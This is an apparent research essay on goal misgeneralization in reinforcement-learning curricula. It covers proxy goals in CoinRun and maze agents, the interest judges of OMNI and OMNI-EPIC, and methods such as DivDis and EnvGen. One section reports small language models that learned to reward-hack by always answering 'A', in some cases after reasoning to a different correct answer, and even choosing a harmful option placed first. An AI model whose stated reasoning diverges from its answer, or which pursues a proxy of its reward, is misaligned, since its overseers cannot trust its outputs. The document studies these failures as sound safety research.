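An older experiment by Langosco and colleagues had a more encouraging result. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, agents learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this behavior, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

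The 2% looks much better than the 10% that domain randomization needed in two of the grid worlds, but the games and agents differ, so neither figure is a general threshold. Langosco and colleagues also didn't test any share between 0 and 2%, where most of the grid-world failures occurred.

Many of the moved coins probably didn't penalize the proxy. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the end collected 59% of moved coins. A program that switched at random between moving right, jumping to the right and moving down to the right collected 55.5%, so the agent was mostly picking up coins that happened to be in its way. If the levels used by Langosco and colleagues were similar, fewer than 1% of all their training levels would have penalized the agent for running to the right.

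How far the coin or cheese has to move to break the proxy seems to depend on the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. By contrast, when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a region near the corner of a maze, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

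One agent can also contain more than one proxy. The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest just in front of the wall at the end of the level, which suggests the proxy "reach the wall". Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to test whether the agent's behaviour followed the same proxy. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so the part that chose actions had learned "go right" instead.

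Placing a coin in the middle of a level can distinguish the true goal from both proxies, but distinguishing the proxies from each other required changing the wall. Whether a level distinguishes between goals therefore depends on which two are being compared.

### Proxies that outlast later training

In a system that keeps adding tasks, an agent may learn a proxy goal long before the system adds the level that would correct that goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much the order of training matters. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Finally, the agents chose between pairs of objects, many of which they had never seen in training.

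The choices were surprisingly consistent. In 90% of pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Agents also continued to value features of their first object after training on the second, even when the second had none of them.

If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent that learns to reach red crosses and then trains on black crosses can keep going for crosses and has little reason to learn about black. A proxy goal might block later learning in the same way, as long as it keeps earning reward. Levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal would then be more valuable early in training than late, though Brown and Young didn't test that directly.

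Predicting which feature an agent will learn to pursue is difficult. Shape usually mattered more than colour for these agents, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Language models that learn to answer A

Recent experiments have produced the same kind of failure in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained several small models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate every time, but "solve the problem" and "choose A" received the same reward, so α was zero.

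The researchers then tested the models on new problems with the correct answer in random positions. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. It got 67% right when the options had been shuffled in training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly learned to solve the problems despite the same incentive to choose A, which is consistent with the theorem that a proxy is possible but not inevitable.

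Some models could still do the maths. One correctly worked out that the answer was $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The researchers counted such cases in two ways for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A strict check for the right number in the reasoning found them in 19% of answers, while a language model judging the reasoning found them in 66%. The true rate is uncertain, but the model clearly still had the skill in many answers that looked like failures.

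Shuffling the options afterwards for 200 more training steps only partly corrected the habit of choosing A, even though about three quarters of the shuffled questions distinguish that habit from answering correctly, because the right answer isn't A. In two of its three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A for about 84% of questions from other subjects. This agrees with Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist, although the later training was short.

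Pursuing a goal in the world is much more complex than choosing letters, and there is less evidence about language models that act as agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one such agent in grid worlds where two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key. The key influenced which path the agent took. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would make this similar to the key-hoarding proxy. This remains a guess because they didn't train the model on levels with and without useful keys.

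Agents can also stray from their goal for reasons unrelated to the choice of training levels. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents drifted further from their instructions when their recent history contained more examples of other behaviour. Training on levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one may not prevent this.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built a model whose accuracy on questions with one label fell to zero when it was trained on identical questions with another label (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, 2026).

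Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar also asked their models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose it in 84% of 50 attempts, compared with 4% before training. When the researchers swapped the two options without changing their wording, the model never chose killing. This showed that the model had learned to prefer the first position, rather than that its values had changed. Training on over a thousand different maths problems had not separated this preference from a preference for the right answer, because the right answer was always first.

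## Whether a judge of interest keeps or removes those situations

Training corrects a proxy goal only when the agent encounters levels where pursuing the proxy reduces its reward. A judge of interest affects which levels the agent practises on, so it could make such levels more common or nearly eliminate them.

One remark in the OMNI-EPIC paper suggests that a judge of interest might remove these situations. Faldor and colleagues warn that a large space of tasks contains countless learnable ones that aren't meaningful, such as "kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions". But researchers moved the target in CoinRun and in the mouse's maze to discover that agents had learned to go to a place instead of to the coin or the cheese. Similarly, a robot that always kicks the ball straight ahead looks the same as one that aims at the goal until someone moves the goal.

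The example makes sense for OMNI-EPIC, which trains a separate agent on every task it accepts. Training a hundred agents to each kick a ball at a different spot would rarely be worth the compute. But a program can also move the goal between attempts at a single task while one agent trains, which adds almost no computation and forces the agent to look where the goal is. Whether the system keeps a new position therefore depends largely on whether it enters as a new task, which the judge may reject, or as a new level of an old task, which the judge doesn't assess separately.

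### "Gather wood" and "collect wood"

An experiment in the OMNI paper's appendices shows how a judge can discard tasks that an agent still needs to practise. Zhang and colleagues gave every Crafter task five extra names by swapping its verb for a synonym. For example, "collect wood" also appeared as "gather", "harvest", "procure", "acquire" and "amass wood", all with the same success condition. This turned the 15 interesting tasks into 90 and the 90 numerical repeats into 540. The 1,023 impossible tasks stayed in the set. Each curriculum ran ten times for 30 million steps.

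The agent received each task as a "bag of words", an encoding that records which words a task contains but not what they mean, so it had to learn from rewards that "gather" and "collect" mean the same thing. GPT-3 nevertheless labelled "gather wood" boring once the agent had learned "collect wood". Zhang and colleagues explain that GPT-3 labelled tasks as if the agent already understood language.

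They then added to the prompt that the agent has no prior knowledge of language and perceives synonymous tasks as completely different. With this prompt, GPT-3 labelled the synonyms as interesting. The table shows median results, including those for the oracle, the hand-built judge that counts synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting.

| Curriculum | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 90) | Average success rate on interesting and boring tasks |
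|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 80 | 20 | 8% |
| Learning progress alone | 302 | 53 | 32% |
| OMNI, original prompt | 307 | 66 | 31% |
| OMNI, prompt that describes the agent | 393 | 66 | 43% |
| Oracle | 389 | 66 | 42% |

With the original prompt, adding the judge to learning progress barely increased the total number of tasks learned. Agents learned 66 interesting tasks with either prompt, so nearly all the tasks missing under the original prompt were numerical repeats. This may be because the agent could often ignore the verb. Stone is the only thing in the list that it can both collect and place, so the other words are usually enough to identify the task.

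A judge trained on human writing could make a similar mistake in the maze. People who can find cheese in one corner of a maze can find it elsewhere, so the judge could reasonably predict that a mouse that has mastered the first task would gain nothing from the second. That prediction would be wrong if the mouse had learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

The researchers could correct the synonym mistake with one addition to the prompt only because they knew what the agent lacked. They had designed its input themselves, and they could tell from the oracle's higher score that something was wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that building an oracle won't always be possible in more complex domains. If a proxy goal is unknown, nobody can yet know what to add to the prompt.

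They also tried letting the language model find the problem itself. When GPT-3 and GPT-4 were shown that the agent's success rates differed between synonyms, each gave a plausible explanation and changed its labels. These were preliminary examples without training runs, but the idea could also apply to proxy goals if someone records success separately for the levels that matter. If "reach the cheese" is a single task and the mouse misses the cheese in one maze out of a thousand, the overall success rate alone gives a judge no sign of a problem.

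### Applying the filter to the maze

OMNI doesn't choose between levels, but a rough calculation can show what its filter would do if someone listed them as separate tasks. Suppose the list has 1,000 mazes, with the cheese in the corner in 900 of them and elsewhere in the other 100, so that α, the share of distinguishing levels, is 10%. (This assumes that the mouse can reach the cheese in all of them and that going to the corner misses it in all 100.) If every maze shows equal learning progress, the share of practice that goes to moved cheese is

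(total weight of the 100 moved-cheese mazes) / (total weight of all 1,000 mazes),

where an interesting maze has a weight of 1 and a boring one has a weight of 0.001.

| Mazes that the judge labels interesting | Share of practice with moved cheese |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 (no filtering) | 10% |
| The 900 with cheese in the corner | 0.011% |
| The 100 with moved cheese | 99.1% |
| One with cheese in the corner | 5.0% |
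| One of each kind | 37% |

The calculation is 0.1 / 900.1 in the second row and 100 / 100.9 in the third. The same filter can therefore cut the share of distinguishing levels in training by a factor of 900 or raise it to about 99%.

The low figure would probably be low enough to preserve the proxy. In the grid world with cheese in the corner, domain randomization needed roughly 10% distinguishing levels to produce the intended goal and failed at 1%. In a run of 200 million steps with attempts of equal length, the filter would leave about 22,000 steps with moved cheese instead of 20 million. An inconsistent judge would do less harm. If it let through ten of the 100 moved-cheese mazes, they would make up 1.1% of the mazes kept, a share at which the regret-based methods still succeeded.

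OMNI's sorting procedure makes some of these outcomes more likely than others. It automatically labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting and compares the rest with it. For a mouse that runs to the corner, that task would be a maze with cheese in the corner. If the judge considered every other maze a repeat, half of all practice would take place in that one maze, as in the fourth row. The second row requires a judge that finds new walls interesting but new cheese positions boring. That would be strange, but it might happen if the task descriptions had a lot of detail about the walls and little about the cheese. The third row can't occur exactly, because OMNI would keep the first corner maze, but this lowers the share only to 98%.

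In the last row, 37% of all practice would take place in a single maze with the cheese on a single square. That is far above the level at which domain randomization worked, but the mouse could memorize that maze and run to the corner everywhere else. Teaching it to seek the cheese rather than the corner takes many cheese positions, and a judge that has accepted one may reject the next as a repeat. The regret-based method ACCEL instead produces many small variations of a level where the agent does badly.

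The task descriptions matter as much as the judge. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a program that groups tasks by the similarity of their sentence embeddings and, once one task in a group counts as interesting, treats the rest as boring. When the only boring tasks were numerical repeats, agents learned as well with this program as with GPT-3, so similarity of wording was enough to reproduce OMNI's main result in Crafter. GPT-3 had an advantage only when the list also contained compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". A judge given only the words "reach the cheese" can't tell the mazes apart, because the words are the same wherever the cheese is.

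### Steady failure doesn't count as progress

The calculation assumes equal learning progress, which overstates progress in the moved-cheese mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner fails every time in these mazes, so the fast and slow averages of its success rate are both zero, and so is the difference between them. If it runs into the cheese by chance in 5% of attempts, both averages settle at 5% and the difference is still zero.

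Regret gives the opposite ranking because, with a reward of 1 for the cheese and no discounting, the mouse's regret in these mazes is between 0.95 and 1, close to the maximum. A curriculum based on regret would train the mouse on these mazes first, while one based on learning progress would not rank them above mazes that the mouse has already mastered.

These levels stay in training, however, because the S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that turns progress into practice never reaches zero. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 mazes, all with cheese in the corner, show progress of 0.2 and the rest show none. With a plain sigmoid, each of the others gets 45% as much practice as one of the 50, and the moved-cheese mazes together keep 9.4% of practice. A curve centred higher, like the one in the original Minecraft curriculum, would leave them less.

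Learning progress can also speed up a correction once it has started. If the fast average in the moved-cheese mazes rises to 5% while the slow one is still at 0.5%, the function that stretches low success rates turns the difference into progress of 0.28, which is more than for an improvement from 10% to 20%. A loss of skill also counts as progress, so the curriculum would return to these mazes if the mouse had begun to find the moved cheese and then started running to the corner instead. But a boring label multiplies all of this by 0.001, so the mouse could get almost no practice in these mazes even after a correction had begun.

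When a language model proposes the tasks, the agent's failures can lead it to avoid the levels that would help. In OMNI's kitchen, GPT-4 received a list of tasks the agent couldn't do yet and an instruction not to suggest them again. Tasks already in the set stayed there, but GPT-4 couldn't increase practice on any one of them. OMNI-EPIC's generator also tends to avoid tasks that resemble earlier failures. Avoiding these tasks is sensible when the agent lacks a skill, but an agent that has the skill and uses it for the wrong goal most needs to practise the situations where it fails. Neither system distinguishes the two cases.

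### Variation that the judge doesn't control

OMNI's judge doesn't control the random landscapes in Crafter or the random rooms, objects and positions in BabyAI. An agent in BabyAI can't rely on a fixed location or a particular colour, whatever the judge decides. For such proxies, the environment's designers set the share of distinguishing levels.

In the kitchen, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues trained their agents in a single floor plan with every object in a fixed place. An agent told to pick up the apple could learn where the apple is without learning what one looks like. GPT-4 could propose endless new tasks there, but it could not rearrange the room before an attempt began.

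An agent that learns many tasks at once also has some protection, because its instructions vary and it would fail most of its tasks if it ignored them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Starace (2023) on using natural-language task descriptions to steer agents towards the intended goal. But an agent that follows instructions can still misunderstand them. A mouse that trains on both "reach the cheese" and "reach the exit" must learn to tell the two apart, but it can learn that "cheese" means the corner.

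A prompt can direct the judge towards tasks that generalize. For BabyAI, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4 to look for varied skills that would help the agent with new requests or help it "transfer what it has learned in this environment to other environments". This is close to asking for training that prevents proxy goals, since a proxy goal is one that fails to transfer.

The same prompt gives GPT-4 a broad request for transfer, but its worked examples mark every recombination of known skills as boring. For an agent that can open doors and go to objects, the examples reject both "go to some object, then open some door" and "open some door, then go to some object". An agent that always went to the object first would succeed at the first task and fail at the second, so together they could reveal whether it follows the whole instruction. The examples therefore exclude some of the tasks that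 would test for transfer.

Rejecting combinations helps agents learn more tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs of tasks to Crafter as extra boring tasks, agents learned a median of 96 tasks with OMNI, 67 with learning progress alone and 101 with the oracle. But we can't tell from the number of tasks learned which goals the agents were pursuing.

### Where OMNI-EPIC puts the goal

OMNI-EPIC has more control over levels, because a language model writes the code that places every object. The paper prints the code of 21 tasks from its main example run. These tasks differ in what happens to the goal between attempts. The goal is the place the robot or an object has to reach, or the thing the robot has to knock over.

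| Position of the goal | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same place in every attempt | 15 | Platforms across lava or water, a row of dominoes, a wall to climb |
| Same path in every attempt | 2 | A football goal that slides from side to side |
| New random place in every attempt | 3 | Two cube-pushing tasks, a tower of blocks |
| No goal position | 1 | Dodging balls |

In 17 of the 20 tasks with a goal, the goal's position is the same on every attempt, and in all 17 it lies along the positive x-axis from the robot's starting point. Ten of these tasks only require the robot to reach a place, by crossing bridges, jumping between platforms or avoiding obstacles. A robot that has learned to keep going forward would do as well in them as one that looks for the far platform. The agents in CoinRun learned much the same proxy when the coin was always at the right-hand end.

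In the drawbridge task, for example, the robot has to touch a button to lower a bridge, then cross it. But the button lies on the straight line between the robot's starting point and the far platform, so a robot that drives forward will run into it. The robot could learn to complete the task without learning that the button affects the bridge. Moving the button to the side would expose this, but if that version were proposed as a separate task, it would look much like one that only shifts the goal slightly.

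For six tasks, moving the goal wouldn't be enough, because part of the reward depends on how fast a ball or box moves along the x-axis, wherever the goal is. If someone moved the goal to the robot's left without changing the reward code, the robot would still earn reward for pushing the ball straight ahead. This would violate Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumption that distinguishing levels have a correct reward.

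The two tasks with a sliding goal look like a better test of whether the robot is aiming. The goal is three metres wide and moves up to two metres to either side of its starting point, so a ball kicked straight ahead at a random moment would pass between the posts only about 54% of the time. This gives the robot a reason to be more precise. However, the ball always starts in the same place, and the goal starts from the same point and follows the same path in every attempt, so the robot could learn when to kick without ever looking at the goal. A goal that started in a random place would be less interesting to watch than a moving one, but more useful for testing whether the robot aims.

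Another football task varies the wrong object. The ball's position changes by up to two metres to either side while the goal stays in the same place, so the robot has to look for the ball but not the goal.

Efforts to make a task learnable can also remove variation. One course had obstacles in random positions, and the robot failed to cross it. The revised program arranges them in a regular grid. This change made sense as a way to help the robot learn, but the robot could then cross the course with a single memorized detour.

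Three tasks do randomize the position of the goal. For the cubes and the tower, the language model's descriptions specify a random location, and the code provides one. The judge accepted all three tasks, so it doesn't reject a task just for randomizing positions. The variation could help in only two of them, because the third, Task 19, has a faulty success check that ignores the cube.

The long run without training is similarly mixed. In one task, a robot must search a two-storey building for a person, but the layout never changes and the person's location is "fixed for now". An agent could complete it by learning a route to one room, without searching. The words "for now" allow for a later version in which the person moves, but that version would have to pass as a new task. Other descriptions from the same run include more randomness, such as one that places target zones for a ball at random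 distances and another that places a ball somewhere between 10 and 20 metres from the robot. Faldor and colleagues hand-picked these descriptions to show the variety of the tasks, so the sample isn't representative.

These counts come from one generator's output in 2024. They can't be used to infer what the judge would prefer, because it never had to choose between a fixed and a random version of the same task. The example programs in the generator's prompt may also have encouraged fixed positions, and current models might randomize more often. One prompt in the paper, from an experiment without the request for learnable tasks, has rules about mazes, target zones and survival rewards but none about varying positions between attempts. Adding such a rule would take one line and wouldn't involve the judge.

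### When a new task breaks an old proxy

New tasks can also expose a proxy by accident. In 11 of the 21 printed tasks, the robot has to push, kick, touch or knock over something. That thing is red in all of them except the tower, whose ten blocks are all different colours. An agent trained on these 11 tasks might learn to approach anything red. But in four of the other tasks, the robot has to avoid red balls or red obstacles. A single agent trained on all 21 would lose reward in those four if it approached everything red, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

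The correction would be incomplete. In three of the four tasks, the red things to avoid are moving, and in the fourth they are rocks of a darker red. The red things the robot should approach are all bright red and stay still until it reaches them. The agent could therefore learn to approach bright red things that don't move, which is still not what any of the tasks require. Varied tasks rule out many simple rules, but not a rule that fits every task.

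OMNI-EPIC's separate agents don't get even this benefit in full. An agent that learns to kick a red ball never has to dodge one, unless its starting policy comes from an agent that did. Faldor and colleagues describe varying the colours between environments as a form of domain randomization. This is true of the scenery, which includes blue water, orange lava and rainbow bridges, but much less true of the objects the robot has to use.

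The same separation limits what new goal positions could achieve. Suppose the judge accepted a task with the goal on the left after one with the goal straight ahead. The new agent would start from the old policy and learn to kick to the left. The archive would then hold one agent that kicks straight ahead and another that kicks left, and neither would need to look at the goal. OMNI-EPIC never tests the first agent on the new position.

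Training one agent on all the tasks that the judge selects would make better use of them. The long run produced several tasks in which a robot retrieves something and brings it to a given place. One takes place outdoors, another in connected rooms and a third on two levels joined by a ramp. They also differ in the number of objects and the time allowed. Faldor and colleagues suggest that such variations could produce robust and adaptable agents. Because the surroundings change while the goal stays the same, it should be harder for an agent to succeed by memorizing a place. The judge seems more likely to keep tasks that vary in this way, since each world is clearly different from the last.

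There is little evidence on whether broad variety has this effect on goals. Varied walls didn't stop the mouse from running to the corner, and varied maths problems didn't stop small language models from learning to answer A. But the variety in both cases was within a single task, so neither shows what many different tasks would do. DiCode's agents did better in unseen Craftax worlds after training in varied ones, but an agent could score higher either because it has the intended goal or because it has become better at pursuing a proxy.

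Brown and Young's experiments are closer to this case because their agents often kept valuing features of a first object after training on a second. If later tasks in an open-ended system also have only a weak effect on earlier habits, an accidental correction might come too late to help much.

### The missing experiment

Neither OMNI paper tests whether a judge of interest makes proxy goals more or less likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied goal misgeneralization under training methods that maximize diversity or learnability. They thought such methods might help to the extent that they train the agent on distinguishing levels. Their remark applies closely to OMNI, which selects for learnability and a human notion of diversity.

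The existing results can't reliably distinguish an agent with the intended goal from one with a well-matched proxy. Zhang and colleagues counted the tasks that agents could complete in levels from the same source as their training levels. Faldor and colleagues recorded whether each agent passed the success check in its training environment. Both kinds of agent would get nearly the same score on either measure.

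## Aiming task generation at proxy goals directly

A language model judging whether a new task is interesting compares it with old ones. Checking whether the task would correct a proxy goal instead requires comparing how an agent with the true goal and an agent with the proxy goal would each act in it. But nobody knows in advance which proxy to compare. Some methods get around this by training several models that fit the same data in different ways. A language model might also be able to guess likely proxies.

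### Models that fit the data but disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It can label every training picture correctly using either the animal or the background. The two rules would give different labels to a cow in the desert, but the training data contain no such picture.

Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. It needs labelled training pictures and a second, unlabelled set that mixes animals and backgrounds. Training minimizes

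Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled pictures, and I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled ones. R(fᵢ) keeps a head's overall mix of answers plausible, which prevents the head from labelling every unlabelled picture a camel. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

Minimizing the mutual information between the heads' answers pushes them to use different features. Rewarding the heads for contradicting each other would be simpler, but a head that always gives the opposite answer still uses the same feature. If two heads each label half of the pictures as cows, their mutual information is one bit whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero only when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, as when one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background.

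To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ. It then gets the true labels for the pictures with the largest differences and keeps the head that predicts the most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, though in one experiment a single label was enough.

The researchers tested DivDis on photographs of birds, with every waterbird in the training set shown against water and every landbird against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%. Separate networks tend to find the same easy rule. Someone who trained several mice from different random starting points might also get several that all run to the corner, so the training must push them to disagree. DivDis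 did worse than another method on pictures of faces, where the link between label and misleading feature was weaker. It reached 55% on the hardest group, against 81% for a method that the researchers tuned using knowledge of the groups.

*CoinRun*, by Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI and colleagues, applies the idea to an agent. The agent first trained in levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places, and recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One gave a high score for reaching the end of the level, and the other for reaching the coin.

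A person chose between two images, one typical of each hypothesis, which provided one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. Afterward, it collected the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent. A "prudent" agent, which received no human answer and pursued the average of the two hypotheses, reached 65.4%.

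This is encouraging because the agent never received a true reward for a moved coin. But ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't examine how it produced exactly these two hypotheses. The agent also missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the paper doesn't separate the coins it ignored from those it died trying to reach.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future work treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels instead of trusting the reward there. The prudent agent is a simple version of this idea. Disagreement can show where a person should check the reward, so the person needs to answer only a few questions.

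Both methods need situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, though these situations needn't be labelled. If the cheese is in the corner of every available maze, a mouse that seeks corners will behave the same way as one that seeks cheese. The number of heads also matters, since two heads can't represent the true goal and three rivals.

### Rewriting environments after failures

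Like DiCode, other systems give a language model a report on the agent's performance and have it redesign the environment. *EnvGen* (Zala, Cho et al., 2024) does this for the game Crafter. GPT-4 chooses the settings of a few training environments, such as the terrain, the agent's starting items and how common each resource is, and explains what each environment should teach. The agent trains in these environments for 120,000 steps and in the ordinary game for another 120,000. GPT-4 then receives the agent's success rate on each of the game's 22 achievements and adjusts the environments.

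After four such cycles and a million more steps of ordinary play, the agent scored 32.2%. An agent that spent the same total number of steps in the ordinary game scored 26.4%. An agent that kept GPT-4's first environments throughout scored 29.9%, so the feedback added a little over two points. With an "adversarial" curriculum, which moved towards environments where the agent did worse, the agent scored only 26.8%. As Zala and colleagues describe it, this curriculum favoured poor performance rather than high regret, so the result provides little evidence about regret-based methods.

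*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write obstacle courses for a four-legged robot. Each course is a program that sets the height of the ground and marks eight points for the robot to reach. Eight policies train in parallel on different courses, and the system tests each policy on every course written so far. GPT-4o then receives the courses that produced the best policy, along with that policy's success rate and reward components, and writes variations of those courses.

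After five rounds, the robot was tested on 20 courses that GPT-4o had not seen, and it reached nearly two more points on average than a robot trained on courses designed by people. It did worse when GPT-4o made a fixed set of courses as varied as possible, or kept making courses harder without seeing the robot's results. So variety alone was not the best guide, even for improving capability.

Both systems measure only capability. Zala and colleagues count achievements, and Liang and colleagues count points reached. In *Eurekaverse*, the robot also receives the heading to the next point during training, so it has little opportunity to learn a wrong destination. Zala and colleagues also improved agents in Heist, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues had adapted to show key hoarding. The aim of the game is to steal a gem, but an agent's success at this doesn't show whether it has come to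 value keys for their own sake.

Newer work has mostly kept this focus. DiCode's main result is also about return, and the survey by Li and colleagues describes three kinds of environment change, none of which depends on which goals an environment separates.

A failure report can also lead to the wrong remedy. When the agent in *EnvGen* was bad at collecting coal, GPT-4 designed an environment that concentrated on coal, which is sensible for an agent that lacks a skill. The equivalent for a mouse that runs past the cheese on its way to the corner would be mazes where cheese is easier to get. Putting more cheese near the corner would raise the mouse's success rate without changing its goal.

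### Asking which other goals would fit

These systems ask a language model what the agent should practise next. To find proxy goals, it may be better to ask which goals other than the intended one would explain the agent's success so far. For each of these goals, the model could then suggest the smallest change to a level that would make an agent with that goal fail while an agent with the intended goal could still succeed. The model should list several goals, not just the most likely one, because success in training doesn't show which one the agent has. There appears to be no published test of this proposal.

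A mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is always in the top-left corner. It sees each maze as a picture in which only the cheese is yellow, and an attempt ends when the mouse reaches the cheese. A language model might suggest that the mouse has learned to reach the corner, to reach something yellow or to end the attempt as soon as possible. For each of these goals, the table shows a maze that separates it from the true goal of reaching the cheese. In every maze, the mouse can reach the cheese, and only the cheese earns a reward. A mouse that reaches the corner or a yellow object stays there.

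| Maze | Seeks cheese | Seeks the corner | Seeks yellow things | Seeks a quick end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training maze | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
| Cheese in the bottom-right corner | Gets the cheese | Waits in the empty top-left corner | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
| Cheese in the usual corner, yellow ball near the mouse | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Stays at the ball | Gets the cheese |
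| Cheese in the usual corner, exit near the mouse | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Leaves by the exit |

Each changed maze exposes one proxy and leaves the other two intact. The wish for a quick end is the least obvious of the three because it doesn't involve a place or a visible feature. It fits the training mazes because later rewards count for less, so a mouse that finished sooner always got more reward. The exit exposes this goal only if the mouse already knows what exits do, so it would have to practise in mazes with exits first.

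A single maze could also test for all three proxies if the cheese, the ball and the exit were in different places and the top-left corner were empty. Where the mouse went would then suggest which goal it had learned.

The model's suggestions don't all have to be right. If it names a proxy that the mouse would never have learned, training against it wastes some time but does little other harm, provided the reward is correct. A program can also check a suggested level before the agent trains there. Suppose the language model writes the rival goal as a second reward function. In a small maze, a planning algorithm can find the best policy for that goal, π̃, and the best policy for the true goal, π*. The separation between them is

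S(θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π̃, θ),

where U is the return under the true reward. If several policies are equally good for the rival goal, π̃ should be the one with the lowest true return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discount each later step by a factor of 0.999, so cheese 20 steps away is worth 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.98. A mouse that waits in an empty corner gets nothing, which makes S about 0.98. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, both returns are zero, so S is zero and the program can discard the maze. The check applies their definition of a distinguishing level to one named proxy. For a robot in a physics simulator, it would require training a policy for each rival goal, which costs much more.

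### Letting the model propose and regret select

Regret and disagreement can only select useful levels from those available. When the generator never moved the cheese, people had to think of letting the regret-based method ACCEL move it. A language model could write edits like this from its list of rival goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable adversaries to be better at finding or constructing the rare levels that matter, which is a reason to try a strong language model in this role.

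A combined system could first give the language model the task, the reward code and a description of how the levels vary. The model would suggest rival goals and an edit to expose each one. After a program confirmed that the edited levels worked, the agent would attempt them, and the curriculum would keep those with high regret. Further edits would produce variations, and the agent's results on each kind of level would go back to the model.

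Those variations should preserve whatever makes a level distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a version of ACCEL that repositioned the cheese in every edited maze, at random with probability α and otherwise in the corner. It did worse than standard ACCEL, which kept the cheese where it was. If α is 0.1%, the modified version puts the cheese back in the corner in 99.9% of its copies of a useful maze, making them ordinary again, while standard ACCEL can fill its collection with mazes that have the cheese outside the corner.

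Regret estimates would still be a weak point, as they were in the world with keys and chests. The language model could help by writing a solution along with each level, such as an order in which to collect the keys and open the chests. If running that solution gives a return U_ref, the estimate becomes

estimated regret = max(U_ref, best past return) − current return.

Apart from random variation between attempts, this estimate never exceeds the true regret, because every return in it was actually achieved in the level. It would be more accurate than an estimate based only on the agent's own history whenever the written solution does better than the agent ever has. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best return, which would serve the same purpose but could share the first agent's weaknesses.

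Beukman and colleagues' T-shaped mazes would still be a problem, because the agent would have high regret that it cannot reduce when compared with a solution written by someone who can see which way to turn. The curriculum could drop levels where regret stays high after a lot of practice, but it might also drop levels where the agent is just slow to give up a proxy.

Measuring disagreement between policies doesn't require knowing the best possible return. *Eurekaverse* already trains eight policies and tests each on every course, so it has the data to find courses where they behave differently. But most of the eight start each round as copies of the previous round's best policy, and the rest as copies of the runner-up, so they probably behave similarly. Policies trained separately and pushed to differ, like the heads in DivDis, would be more likely to reveal a proxy goal.

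A proxy goal that the language model doesn't name could still go undetected. Models are likely to suggest goals that people have words for, such as places, colours and objects, but an agent might respond to a pattern of pixels that has no name. Regret can detect such a proxy, but only if some level makes the proxy fail. Random edits would therefore be worth keeping alongside the ones that the model suggests.

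Wrong rewards are a problem for all of these methods, though the model's written solution offers a partial check. A solution that clearly completes the task but earns a low return suggests an error in the reward.

### A direct test of a judge of interest

Researchers could use existing tools to measure whether a model that judges how interesting levels are keeps or removes distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three grid worlds have known proxies, and their level generators can set α, the share of distinguishing levels, to any value.

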